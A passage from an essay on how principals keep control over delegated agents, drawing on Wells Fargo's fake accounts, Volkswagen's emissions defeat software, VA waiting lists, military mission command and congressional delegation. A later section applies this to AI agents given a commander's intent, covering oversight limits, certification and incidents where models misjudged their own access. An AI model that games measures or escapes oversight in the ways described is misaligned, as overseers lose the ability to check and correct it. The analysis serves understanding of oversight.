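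Values also take longer to acquire than skills, so a clan needs stable membership and works poorly when people come from very different backgrounds. The Japanese firms in Ouchi's 1980 paper hired inexperienced workers, taught them to accept the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependants. The firms could direct these workers without measuring anyone's performance. Hospitals rely on the long training of doctors and nurses, and armies on the shared training of officers.

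Somebody still has to judge whether people hold the shared values. Ouchi suggests that a manager in the parts warehouse can supervise foremen less if he promotes only workers who show a deep commitment to the firm's objectives. But to identify those workers, he or someone he trusts has to have watched them work. Similarly, trainee doctors make decisions under supervision before they make them alone, and scientists show colleagues their reasoning in seminars and journal articles.

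Clan control is therefore partly a way of seeing decisions earlier, when mistakes do less harm, and using them to judge the person. Its advantage over reviewing decisions later is that the judgement, if right, also covers cases that nobody foresaw and nobody will review, where written instructions fail according to premise 1.

The judgement may still be wrong, for the reasons that Prat and Bernstein give. A candidate who knows that promotion depends on showing commitment has every reason to show it, and the people assessing him may see only what the factory managers saw. The evidence also becomes outdated, because the foreman or his job may change after the promotion. If the whole group drifts together, his colleagues are unlikely to notice, because their own standards have moved too. Ouchi says that evaluation in a clan is so subtle and slow that, without high commitment, it can drift quite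 far off course before anyone corrects it. A manager who saw the foreman's decisions and promoted him ten years ago needs evidence from the years since to learn whether the foreman has drifted.

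## Targets whose pursuit nobody examined: Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and the Veterans Affairs waiting lists

Large organisations mostly look for such evidence in figures like sales, test results or waiting times. Premise 3 holds that these outcome measures do not reliably show when agents have drifted from what the principal wants. In all three scandals, the figures looked good while the people producing them cheated. This supports the premise if executives could not see the cheating or did not look, but not if they knew and later denied it, because the figures did not mislead an executive who knew. Which of these happened can differ between levels of the same organisation, since a division head who hides what she knows may leave the board above her unable to see the cheating.

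### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted each customer to hold more of its products, a strategy known as cross-selling. It told investors how many products the average household held, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Its Community Bank division, which ran the branches, turned this strategy into sales goals for regions, branches and individual bankers. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. The division's leaders often knew the goals were out of reach, and staff called them "50/50 plans" because only half the regions were expected to meet them. This account comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors prepared with an outside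 law firm.

Thousands of employees met their goals by cheating. They opened accounts and ordered debit cards in customers' names without permission, and some forged signatures. Others talked customers into accounts they didn't need, or signed up their own relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Consultants hired by the bank identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers might not have authorised. Lawyers for former executives dispute how regulators made their estimates, and the true number will probably never be known, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

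The cross-selling figure showed almost no sign of this. Forensic analysts later recalculated it without the accounts that had never received a real deposit, the accounts that staff might have funded themselves and the credit cards that customers might not have authorised, and it did not fall by more than 0.04 in any quarter. This may be partly because the bank generally closed empty accounts within 60 to 90 days, so few were open at any one time. But in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which settled a criminal investigation in 2020, the bank accepted that unused and unauthorised products had substantially affected the figure. The analysts' result and the bank's admission may both be right, because the analysts left in some unwanted products, such as accounts that customers had agreed to and funded but never used.

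Another figure did show that something was wrong. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum, which the division tracked, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. That counts against any strong version of premise 3. But an empty account might belong to a customer who had changed his mind, had been pressured by a banker, or did not know the account existed. In August 2012, a member of the division's planning team wrote that it would be hard to tell the honest cases, which he compared to buying a bread maker and never using it, from the others. Managers called all of them "slippage" and accepted a certain amount as a normal part of retail business. Separating the cases would have required asking the customers.

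The division also began to reward this figure. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if their rate was below 85%, and at one time a banker got no credit for a new account until it held $100. So some bankers moved a customer's money from an old account into the new one, or deposited their own money and withdrew it again. The rate recovered to over 95% by 2016, but nobody could have known from the rate alone how much of the recovery was genuine. Much of it probably was, because the division had eased its goals and the number of suspected fake deposits fell between late 2013 and mid-2015.

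Staff also interfered with the customer surveys by entering false telephone numbers so that the bank could not reach people who might give a poor score. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the good survey results as a sign that the division was well led.

Wells Fargo's audit department repeatedly rated the division's controls "Effective" and in 2013 rated its culture "Strong". The auditors had checked that a process existed for catching offenders and had read the bonus plans, but they had not interviewed bankers or reviewed individual allegations, so the audits did not examine decisions.

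Investigators elsewhere in the bank had examined individual cases. In August 2004, one of their managers reported that cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt they could not meet their goals honestly and feared for their jobs, the report said. The manager suggested reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing theirs. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer were among those who received the report, but the directors' inquiry found no evidence that it went any higher. The investigators had identified the cause by looking at decisions, but they had no power to change the goals, which the bank abolished twelve years later.

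### What the chief executive and the board knew

By late 2013, Stumpf knew that the division was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, roughly 1% of its staff. This pleased him, because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure counted only the people the bank had caught, and the bank could influence how many it caught. In one investigation, for example, the division looked for employees who had changed at least 50 telephone numbers in three months. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's former risk officer, told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals over five years came to less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, but it also counts only the people the bank caught.

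Before 2014, papers for the board's audit committee mentioned sales misconduct among other internal frauds, but nobody marked it as a noteworthy risk. Management first marked it as one in February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about branches in the city. A year later, management lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In May 2015, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed.

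Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her colleagues told the committee that 230 people had lost their jobs after an investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but it was removed during a conference call. The participants whom the lawyers interviewed all said they could not remember why. The audit committee received accurate annual totals in May 2016. That September, the directors learned from a settlement with regulators that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since January 2011.

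In its agreement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that the division's leaders knew the misconduct was widespread and had played it down to the board and to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The OCC ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million, but she denies its allegations, and in 2025 it settled the case without requiring her to pay anything.

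Stumpf received complaints from customers and employees, but he or his assistants passed them on without following up, and there is no sign that he ordered an inquiry in 2013 or 2014. The directors came closest to being unable to see what was happening, at least in 2015, when they asked for the right number and did not get it. They concede that they should have demanded more detail. However, this account of the board comes from its own investigation, and Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, was one of the four directors in charge of it.

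The Wells Fargo case supports premise 3 for the chief executive and the board, but not for Tolstedt's division, because the people setting the goals there had been hearing about the cheating since 2002.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's target was a legal limit on exhaust pollution, which regulators checked by testing cars in a laboratory. The company fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The cars polluted far more on the road. The tests accurately measured emissions in the laboratory, but regulators cared about those only as a guide to emissions on the road.

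Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust from cars driven on ordinary roads, in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. They did this without reading the software or learning what any engineer had decided. The public scandal began in September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation. The case is a serious difficulty for premise 3, because an outcome measure can reveal drift when the agent cannot prepare for it.

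In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. His conviction concerned the sale of more than two million cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive-train electronics, received two years and seven months, and Euronews (2025) reported suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months for the other two. The manipulation cost drivers €2.1 billion.

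A manager convicted of fraud over the software was not deceived by its test results, so the fraud inside the engineering departments was not a failure of outcome measures. The four convictions do not settle whether the company's top executives knew about the fraud, did not look for it or could not see it. The case supports premise 3 only if we treat the regulators as the principal, because they relied on a laboratory figure that the company could control. Hadler had left his post about four years before the fraud became public.

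### Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, set a target of seeing patients within 14 days and judged its hospitals by waiting times that their own schedulers recorded. In Phoenix, Arizona, many veterans waited months for a first appointment while manipulated scheduling made the hospital appear to meet its targets, according to the summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

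Official waiting times cover only the patients on the official list. Suppose a hospital sees 60 of 100 new patients after 10 days and the other 40 after 120 days. The average wait is 54 days. If the schedulers keep those 40 off the list, the recorded average is 10 days and the hospital meets its target for every recorded patient. Examining the recorded appointments would not reveal the problem, because all 60 records are correct.

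In May 2014, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported that about 1,700 veterans in Phoenix were missing from the official waiting list. The final report, in August, identified more than 3,500 veterans on an unofficial list. The Washington Times (2014) described a man in his late sixties who had been dead for three months when schedulers tried to book his appointment. An earlier appointment would probably not have saved him. The inspector general could not conclusively link the poor care to patients' deaths.

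The scandal became public that spring through allegations of secret lists and as many as forty deaths. But the inspector general had published eighteen reports on scheduling and appointment problems since 2005, as the veterans' organisation IAVA (2014) pointed out, and by late May was investigating 42 facilities. Officials in Washington had therefore had nine years of warnings and could have checked whether the waiting times were true. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a report on scheduling problems does not necessarily mention hidden lists. It is still more consistent with officials failing to check than with their being unable to find out. Somebody at the Phoenix hospital must have known, since the hospital could not have kept a second list by accident.

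### Whether the goals were to blame

An experiment offers more direct evidence that goals can produce false reports. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked people to make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who had missed a specific goal overstated their results more often than people who had only been told to do their best. They did so even when no money depended on the goal, and the effect was especially strong among those who had narrowly missed it.

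Wells Fargo's files also suggest that pressure to meet sales goals drove misconduct more than bonuses did. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who were dismissed or resigned over sales misconduct. These employees often blamed the goals and the pressure to meet them but rarely mentioned bonuses. However, the lawyers did not choose the files at random, and people caught cheating have a reason to blame pressure rather than greed.

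*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez et al., 2009) argued that such harm is a systematic side effect of setting goals and that organisations set them too freely. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists best known for the theory that specific, difficult goals improve performance, replied that badly set goals were to blame, not goals as such. Much about Wells Fargo fits their reply. Its own managers considered its goals unattainable, other banks had reduced misconduct by changing theirs, and allegations fell after the division eased its goals from 2013, although it was also monitoring staff more closely by then.

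But someone has to be able to tell that a goal is badly set. The division based each year's goals on the previous year's sales, which included many accounts that regional managers called junk. Unwanted accounts opened in one year therefore raised the next year's goal and made it look more achievable. When regional managers complained about this, the division's leaders generally assumed they were haggling for easier goals. The sales figures could not settle the dispute because they were consistent with both views. To find out who was right, the leaders would have had to look at how branches made their sales.

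### Why a rewarded measure stops informing

A reward can make a good measure nearly useless. Suppose half of a bank's branches serve customers well, and these meet their target 80% of the time, while the rest meet it 20% of the time. If head office learns only that a branch has met its target, there is an 80% chance that the branch serves customers well.

Head office starts rewarding success, and three quarters of the branches that would have missed the target fake their results. Good branches now report success 95% of the time and bad ones 80%. A branch that reports success has only a 54% chance of being good, barely above the 50% head office would have assumed without a report. The share of branches reporting success has risen from 50% to 87.5%, although no branch serves customers any better. A reported failure is as informative as before, but only one branch in eight now reports one.

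In April 2015, Tolstedt told the risk committee that 93% of branches had acceptable ratings on a sales quality report card. The division had included the report card in district managers' bonus plans by the end of 2013. Some of the improvement may well have been real, but the directors could not have worked out how much from the percentage. Committee members thought the presentation was too optimistic, and their chairman asked for Tolstedt to come back.

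The measures that stayed reliable in these cases were ones the agent could not influence. Volkswagen's software could not adjust for a test it did not detect, and Wells Fargo's branch managers could not influence the unemployment-insurance cases the bank was already losing by 2004, in which judges criticised its sales incentives. Likewise, ground controllers in Ouchi's example could not fake the moon capsule's return. Premise 3 is therefore too broad if it covers every outcome measure, but it is well supported for figures that agents both produce and are rewarded for, which include most of the figures managers receive.

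Independence is easy to lose, however. After the scandal, Wells Fargo began automatically emailing customers soon after an account was opened in their name, to confirm that they had authorised it. The email is useful only if the address is the customer's, and some bankers had been entering their own.

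## Mission command and commander's intent

An army that practises mission command gives its officers a purpose rather than numerical targets like those Wells Fargo gave its bankers. It expects officers to depart from instructions that no longer serve that purpose. People who think a principal can govern by stating her intent cite mission command more often than any other practice.

Mission command originated in the Prussian army. After Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if they could act on what they knew. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to give the main objective and each unit's mission, and to leave the tactics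 to the officers on the spot. He also thought that commanders gained very little by constantly intervening, because they took over other people's work and ended up with more than they could do. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888.

The American version is in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), also called ADP 6-0. The Army released the manual in August 2019 (Stenson and Crisco, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, 2019) and does not appear to have replaced it since. The Army may revise it, because the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the vice chief of staff, calls for changes in how the Army trains and develops doctrine.

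### Intent, orders and initiative

The Army accepts something close to premise 1. It holds that no plan can account for every possibility and that nobody can keep up with all the decisions a battle requires. So it wants subordinates to make many of them, to a degree "appropriate to the situation". A commander tightly controls an air assault or a river crossing, because many units must act in step, but leaves much more to subordinates in a pursuit.

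A commander's intent has two parts, a purpose and an end state. The purpose has to be broader than the unit's own task, so that subordinates learn why the task matters. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, such as where his force should stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. He may add key tasks, which the force as a whole must accomplish and which he doesn't assign to anyone in particular. He writes the intent himself, in a brief paragraph at most, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

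In a "mission order", the commander tells subordinates what result to achieve and why, but as little as possible about how. They follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If there isn't, or they cannot reach him, they must act, provided that the action serves his intent and is worth the risk of disrupting other units. They report as soon as they can. The Army treats this "disciplined initiative" as a duty, so an officer who sticks to a plan that no longer makes sense has failed in that duty.

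The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A principal can write down only two of them, commander's intent and mission orders.

### One order worked through

In March 1945, American forces had crossed the Rhine, and General Eisenhower had decided to encircle the Ruhr from north and south. The southern force gave the main job to VII Corps, under Major General J. Lawton Collins. His task was to meet the northern force, Ninth Army, at Paderborn, more than 100 kilometres away, and the purpose was to close the ring.

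By 31 March the task no longer suited the purpose. Collins's leading division had stopped ten kilometres short of Paderborn, where the Germans were defending strongly, and its commander had died in action the day before. German troops were also attacking his other division. Collins contacted the commander of Ninth Army and suggested that their forces meet instead at Lippstadt, a village between them. The forces met there the next day and trapped nearly 350,000 German soldiers.

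Collins could change the meeting place because Paderborn mattered only as somewhere to close the ring, but he could not change it on his own because Ninth Army had to go there too. He could not have turned aside to chase an easier target, because that would have left the ring open.

This intent was unusually easy to apply because a ring of troops either closes or it doesn't. Collins could test any new plan against it without knowing anything more about what Eisenhower wanted. The research group leader's AI agent would not be able to test its plans this way against an instruction to keep the calendar manageable.

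### What commanders see

VII Corps issued only 20 field orders in its whole European campaign, about two a month, but Collins kept in close touch with his units. He talked over his main decisions with his division commanders, visited the units doing the most important work, and sent staff officers to the others. When he got back to headquarters, he went through the day with his staff, who then sent out a written summary of what he had told people.

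Commanders often see a subordinate's plan before he carries it out. On 4 April 1864, Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant wrote that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but in the next sentence he asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it six days later. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed Grant that he understood how his campaign fitted into the overall strategy. When Lincoln wrote to Grant later that month, he did not ask for his plan.

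Under current doctrine, subordinates should, where possible, report what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander forbids it. This procedure gives the commander control only if he reads the report in time and knows enough to object.

The commander also lists in advance the information that must reach him, which the U.S. Army calls his critical information requirements. They concern the enemy or his own forces, he ties them to decisions he expects to make, and he keeps them few enough for his staff to remember. The Army recognises that such a list can't be complete. It uses the term "exceptional information" for news that the commander would have listed if he had foreseen it, and subordinates have to identify this themselves and report it at once. Armies therefore have a partial answer to the group leader's difficulty in specifying an alarm for something she had never thought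 about, but it relies on a well-trained person who understands what she would care about.

Reports can mislead without anyone lying, because each headquarters summarises what it receives before passing it on. Liaison officers posted to other headquarters give a commander a second source, as do his own visits, which the Army wants him to make as often as he can. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), described a more deliberate method that he called the "directed telescope". Napoleon sent trusted officers to look at whatever he wanted to know about, whether the enemy, the ground or one of his own corps, and they reported directly to him. Van Creveld thought a commander should use regular reports to decide what to ask and the telescope to get the answer. Charles Dana did this for Stanton in Grant's army, but Wells Fargo's directors had no such observer.

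Officers may regard a "directed telescope", an observer the commander sends to report on their units, as a spy. The Army also warns that a commander who demands complete information burdens subordinates, discourages initiative and can destroy the trust on which mission command depends.

Mission command still involves seeing decisions. Under the Army's own text, commanders who use mission orders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and therefore have to check on them. This is firmer than the corresponding passage in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), which accepted supervision but called for commanders to intervene only to change the overall concept of the operation. Much of the checking happens in training, where a commander can let people make mistakes with little harm and learn how they think, and some happens in reviews after the action. In battle, the commander sees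 plans, exceptions and whatever he goes to look at. The training stage resembles Ouchi's clan control, except that armies keep checking on people after choosing them.

Mission command also takes many commanders. The Army expects each of them to assess subordinates two levels down, which is 20 people if every commander has four units under him. An army with six levels below the top would then have 4,096 units at the bottom and 1,365 commanders above them, or one for every three units. The general at the top sees almost none of the decisions at the bottom, but a commander nearby sees many of them. One person directing 10,000 AI agents has nobody in between, unless other programs do that job.

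### Spicheren

In August 1870, at the start of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke wanted his First Army to wait for the larger Second Army so that they could attack the French together along the river Saar. Karl von Steinmetz, the First Army's commander, resented being held back and moved his troops onto roads that Moltke had given to the Second Army. On 6 August one of his division commanders, Georg von Kameke, crossed the Saar and attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren, mistaking an entire corps for a rearguard.

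Other Prussian commanders, some from the Second Army, heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders. Enough arrived by evening to make the French withdraw, though the Prussians lost more men. French divisions within a few hours' march never reached the fight. Moltke was in Mainz, too far away to influence a battle he had not wanted yet.

Initiative caused the problem at Spicheren as well as solving it, so the Prussian victory alone doesn't make the battle a success for initiative. Kameke knew more than Moltke about the hill in front of him, though not enough, and much less about how a battle there would affect the plan for two armies. In Holmström's model, the agent is the better-informed party, but in a campaign the commander and his subordinate each know something the other needs. An officer who acts on local knowledge can't easily weigh the damage he may do elsewhere.

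Better information would have helped Moltke with Kameke only if he had learned of the attack before it began. It would have helped less with Steinmetz, because Moltke already knew Steinmetz was on the wrong roads and had told him to clear them. Steinmetz made another costly attack at Gravelotte and kept his command until September. Moltke could still correct his own plan. After each major encounter, he decided what to do next based on the new situation, so he didn't need his subordinates to have done what he expected. This preserved his control of the campaign, though he had little control over when serious fighting began.

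The German army had the same trouble in 1940, when lower-level leaders departed from the movement plan and blocked the roads as its tanks crowded through the Ardennes on the way to France. On the second morning, General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty. A few days later, on the river Meuse, he needed those same officers to act on their own judgement. The U.S. Army reasonably treats this story as a lesson in balancing control and initiative, but a commander who must keep adjusting that balance needs to know what his subordinates are doing.

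### Looking without taking over

General Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq in the 2000s, tried to see a great deal and intervene very little, an approach he called "eyes on, hands off". *Team of Teams* (2015) describes a daily video briefing that thousands of people from many units and agencies could join. His officers used to wake him to approve strikes, but he found that he usually had nothing to add to their judgement, which made him the rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's model. He let them decide more for themselves.

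The briefing also let people at every level hear McChrystal reason about other people's problems, so they learned his intent without his having to write it down. He thought decisions became better as well as faster. This is his own account of his command, and the task force was gaining aircraft and analysts at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the briefing contributed. But the case does show that a principal can see a lot without meddling, which the budget model in an earlier section gave some reason to doubt.

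Most commanders may not manage to leave decisions to their subordinates. Air University's *Mission Command*, a guide to writing on the subject, summarises a warning that AI will give senior commanders the same information as their subordinates at the front, and so tempt them to take decisions back. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* treats unequal information as a pillar of mission command and proposes using AI to filter what reaches each level.

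### Doctrine and practice

Critics often object that armies profess mission command but practise close control, and the American armed forces largely concede this. In the introduction to its 2019 manual, the U.S. Army acknowledged that the term "mission command" had replaced "command and control" but often meant the same thing in practice. In 2002, Leonard Wong of the Army War College found that company commanders had more days of mandatory training than days available, which left them little to decide. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) contrasts a doctrine that always praised decentralisation with decades of centralisation "at all levels".

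The Air Force has an example of the harm that can result when forces must wait for approval. On 12 March 1994, French troops serving with the United Nations near Bihac, in Bosnia, came under artillery fire and asked for air support. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes, but they needed approval from the UN Secretary-General's representative, who spent hours seeking a political solution while many soldiers were injured. He did not approve the strike until midnight, and it was then cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and trouble finding the targets again.

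Defenders of mission command can reply that such cases show armies failing to follow their doctrine, and suffering for it. They can add that command was centralised in decades when communications were good, and that a capable enemy would cut those communications. Their best evidence comes from wars in which one side kept control at the top, as France did in 1940 and Russia did in Ukraine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites observers who credited Ukraine's early tactical superiority to mission command. Armies differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are suggestive at most.

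The reply works as a defence of the advice, but less well as a defence of the claim that armies prove large organisations can run on stated intent alone, because armies, by their own account, have seldom tried. Moltke delegated partly because he couldn't see what his subordinates were doing, and many commanders did watch their subordinates once they had the means.

### Giving intent to a program

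Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that AI agents can receive a commander's intent and that the military should treat them as subordinates. He is a cyber officer in the US Air Force, but his evidence comes from a hobby. Since 2023, dozens of AI agents that he runs from his basement have found and bought underpriced computer hardware, even when they could not reach him. This shows that programs can pursue a stated purpose unattended when success is easy to measure and failure costs their owner some money, but not how they would cope with an enemy or with an intent as hard to apply as the group leader's.

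Trust is harder to establish with a program than with an officer. Air University's guide includes a 2021 paper by Captain Nathanial Catt that defines trust in military AI as the belief that a system will help achieve the commander's intent in risky situations. A commander forms that belief about a lieutenant by watching him and assuming that someone who handles hard problems well can handle easy ones. Nichols points out that this assumption does not hold for AI agents. In tests by the research group METR, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, and failed both attempts at one that takes ten seconds. He concludes that commanders should certify agents task by task, which is sensible but does not cover tasks that nobody thought to test.

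Shared understanding can fail too. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. A correct statement of purpose does little to protect an agent that misunderstands its situation, as Kameke did. A thousand AI agents may also run on the same model and share the same flaw, whereas Kameke's neighbours were different people with their own judgement.

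Officers and AI agents differ most in how they can be held accountable. An army can retrain, demote or punish an officer who misuses his freedom. Nichols accepts that an AI agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so he wants the human commander to answer for everything it does, including tasks it gives to other agents. But the U.S. Air Force warns that commanders who must answer for things reasonably beyond their control protect themselves by withholding authority. An officer who bears all the blame for thousands of actions he never saw has a strong reason to approve each one himself or stop using the agents.

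Nichols proposes year-long trials in which ten people run a unit whose other members are all AI agents. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force. Each unit would have to record its orders, the model versions it used, the tasks its agents assigned and every human intervention, and count the tasks that no human wrote. He wants these records so that someone can be held to account. They would make that possible after a failure, but some of the ten people would have to read them to find a problem earlier.

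## Legislatures that delegate: the intelligible principle

The ten people in a unit like the one Nichols proposes would work alongside the agents whose records they had to read. The US Congress is much further from the federal agencies it delegates to. It passes a statute, leaves an agency to work out the details, and may then leave the statute unchanged for decades. The agency issues binding rules and decides individual cases, most of which no member of Congress hears about. American courts have had to decide how much Congress must settle itself before it delegates a decision, and their answer comes close to the view that setting intent and constraints is enough.

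### What Congress has to write down

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass that power on. But in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a case about customs duties, the Supreme Court held that Congress may give others discretion in carrying out a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. In the leading recent case, *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the majority explained that Congress must make clear both the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, which amount to an intent and a set of constraints. Congress must give more guidance when the agency's decisions will affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter, such as what counts as a country grain elevator.

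Only two statutes have failed the test, both in 1935. One let the President ban the transport of petroleum products but set no policy on when he should do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries throughout the country, with little to guide him beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. The Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The judges relied on the rest of each statute to make these phrases more definite.

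Judges apply the test by reading the statute's instructions to the agency. They do not ask whether Congress has since looked at any of the agency's decisions or would notice if the agency strayed, so a statute could pass the test even if Congress did no further checking. The test does take some account of later checking, because in 1941 the Court asked whether a law's standards were clear enough for the courts and the public to tell if the agency had followed them. This suggests that somebody should be able to check the agency's decisions, though not necessarily Congress.

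### A charge on telephone bills

In 1996, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to subsidise communications services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for this through the Universal Service Fund and may pass the cost on to their customers. Every quarter, the FCC sets the contribution rate by dividing the fund's expected spending by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international services. At a rate of 25%, a company that expects $100 million of such revenue owes $25 million. The statute sets no rate or maximum and requires only that the contributions be "sufficient".

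Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that this let the FCC collect whatever it liked. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2025, by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read "sufficient" as a maximum as well as a minimum. If you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, she wrote, you would not think he had followed your instructions. Kagan also found limits on what the FCC could spend the money on, without which the maximum would mean little. The services must be widely used, affordable, and essential to education, health or safety, and must go to the groups that Congress named.

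Kagan did not think a numerical cap would necessarily be better. If Congress let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, the agency would be almost completely free, because a cap that high would never bind, as in the budget model. But a numerical cap is at least easy to enforce without examining the programmes the money pays for. A limit of what is "sufficient" restrains the FCC only if someone examines those programmes, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a charge is too high.

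Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, considered the charge a tax and thought Congress had to set the rate itself. He counted four factors and six principles in the statute, some of them in conflict, and thought the FCC could weigh them as it pleased. He also noted that the rate had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change to the statute, and that annual spending had risen from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion, nearly doubling after inflation. Kagan replied that 1998 was the wrong starting point because some of the programmes had barely begun, and that the companies' payments had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion since 1999, after inflation. Gorsuch answered that what mattered was growth since Congress passed the law.

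The rise to 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it reflects shrinking revenue from services such as long-distance calls. Gorsuch mentioned this decline in a footnote as a partial explanation. If the companies' revenue had kept pace with inflation, a doubling of real spending would have raised the rate from 4% to only 8%. The spending figures are more informative, but their implications depend on the starting year, and they do not show whether any particular subsidy served Congress's purpose. In 2023, for example, the FCC announced that the fund would help put Wi-Fi on school buses. Nobody could judge whether Congress intended that without knowing about the buses. This is some support for premise 3, in a case where nobody accused the agency of falsifying its figures.

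The lawsuit also exposed a disagreement about the constraints. In 1997 the FCC had said that it must consider all the statute's criteria for a service, but that the service need not meet each one. Kagan held that a service must meet every criterion, and the government's lawyer had agreed at the hearing. Gorsuch accused her of rewriting the statute to save it. Whoever was right, Congress had left an important question open for 28 years, as we would expect from premise 1.

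### Approval by silence

The FCC leaves the estimates behind the charge to the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telecommunications companies. The company estimates what the programmes will cost and adds up the revenue that each carrier expects. The FCC then publishes the charge, which counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. In December 2021 the FCC proposed a charge of 25.2%, and Consumers' Research sent in comments asking for 0%. The FCC took no action, and the 25.2% charge went into effect.

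Courts are stricter about delegation to private companies than to agencies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it allowed coal producers to propose prices to a government agency, because they worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance". In principle, an agency that delegates to a private body has to watch it, which Congress doesn't have to do when it delegates to an agency. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit suspected that the FCC had in practice abandoned its responsibility and given the final say to the private company it had delegated to.

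Kagan found that the FCC had kept control. It appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and decides afresh any complaint about the company that is brought to it. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear, which is a form of escalation. The company must also submit its cost estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews both before it publishes the proposed charge. On this account, if the FCC stays silent during the last 14 days, it gives up only a second chance to revise the charge.

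The challengers replied that the earlier review was itself a rubber stamp. The majority considered it enough that the company's proposals could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan added that nobody could be sure why there were so few revisions. The FCC might not be paying attention. But several former commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the two might settle any differences in private. Or the FCC's rules might leave the company so little to decide that they seldom had anything to dispute. Aghion and Tirole gave a similar warning about counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate.

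The FCC probably did control the company, but mainly because the company's job is narrow. The FCC's rules determine who is eligible and how to calculate many of the subsidies, and the revenue side only requires addition. But an FCC that approved every estimate unread would also meet the legal standard. The ruling is therefore poor evidence against premise 5. The majority decided that a formal right to decide satisfies the Constitution, but that doesn't show that the right gives anyone control.

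Gorsuch did not answer Kagan on this point. He thought Congress's delegation to the FCC settled the case, so he did not address the FCC's delegation to the company. But he noted that most of the company's directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the fund, such as schools and libraries, while customers pay for it.

### The courts in 2026

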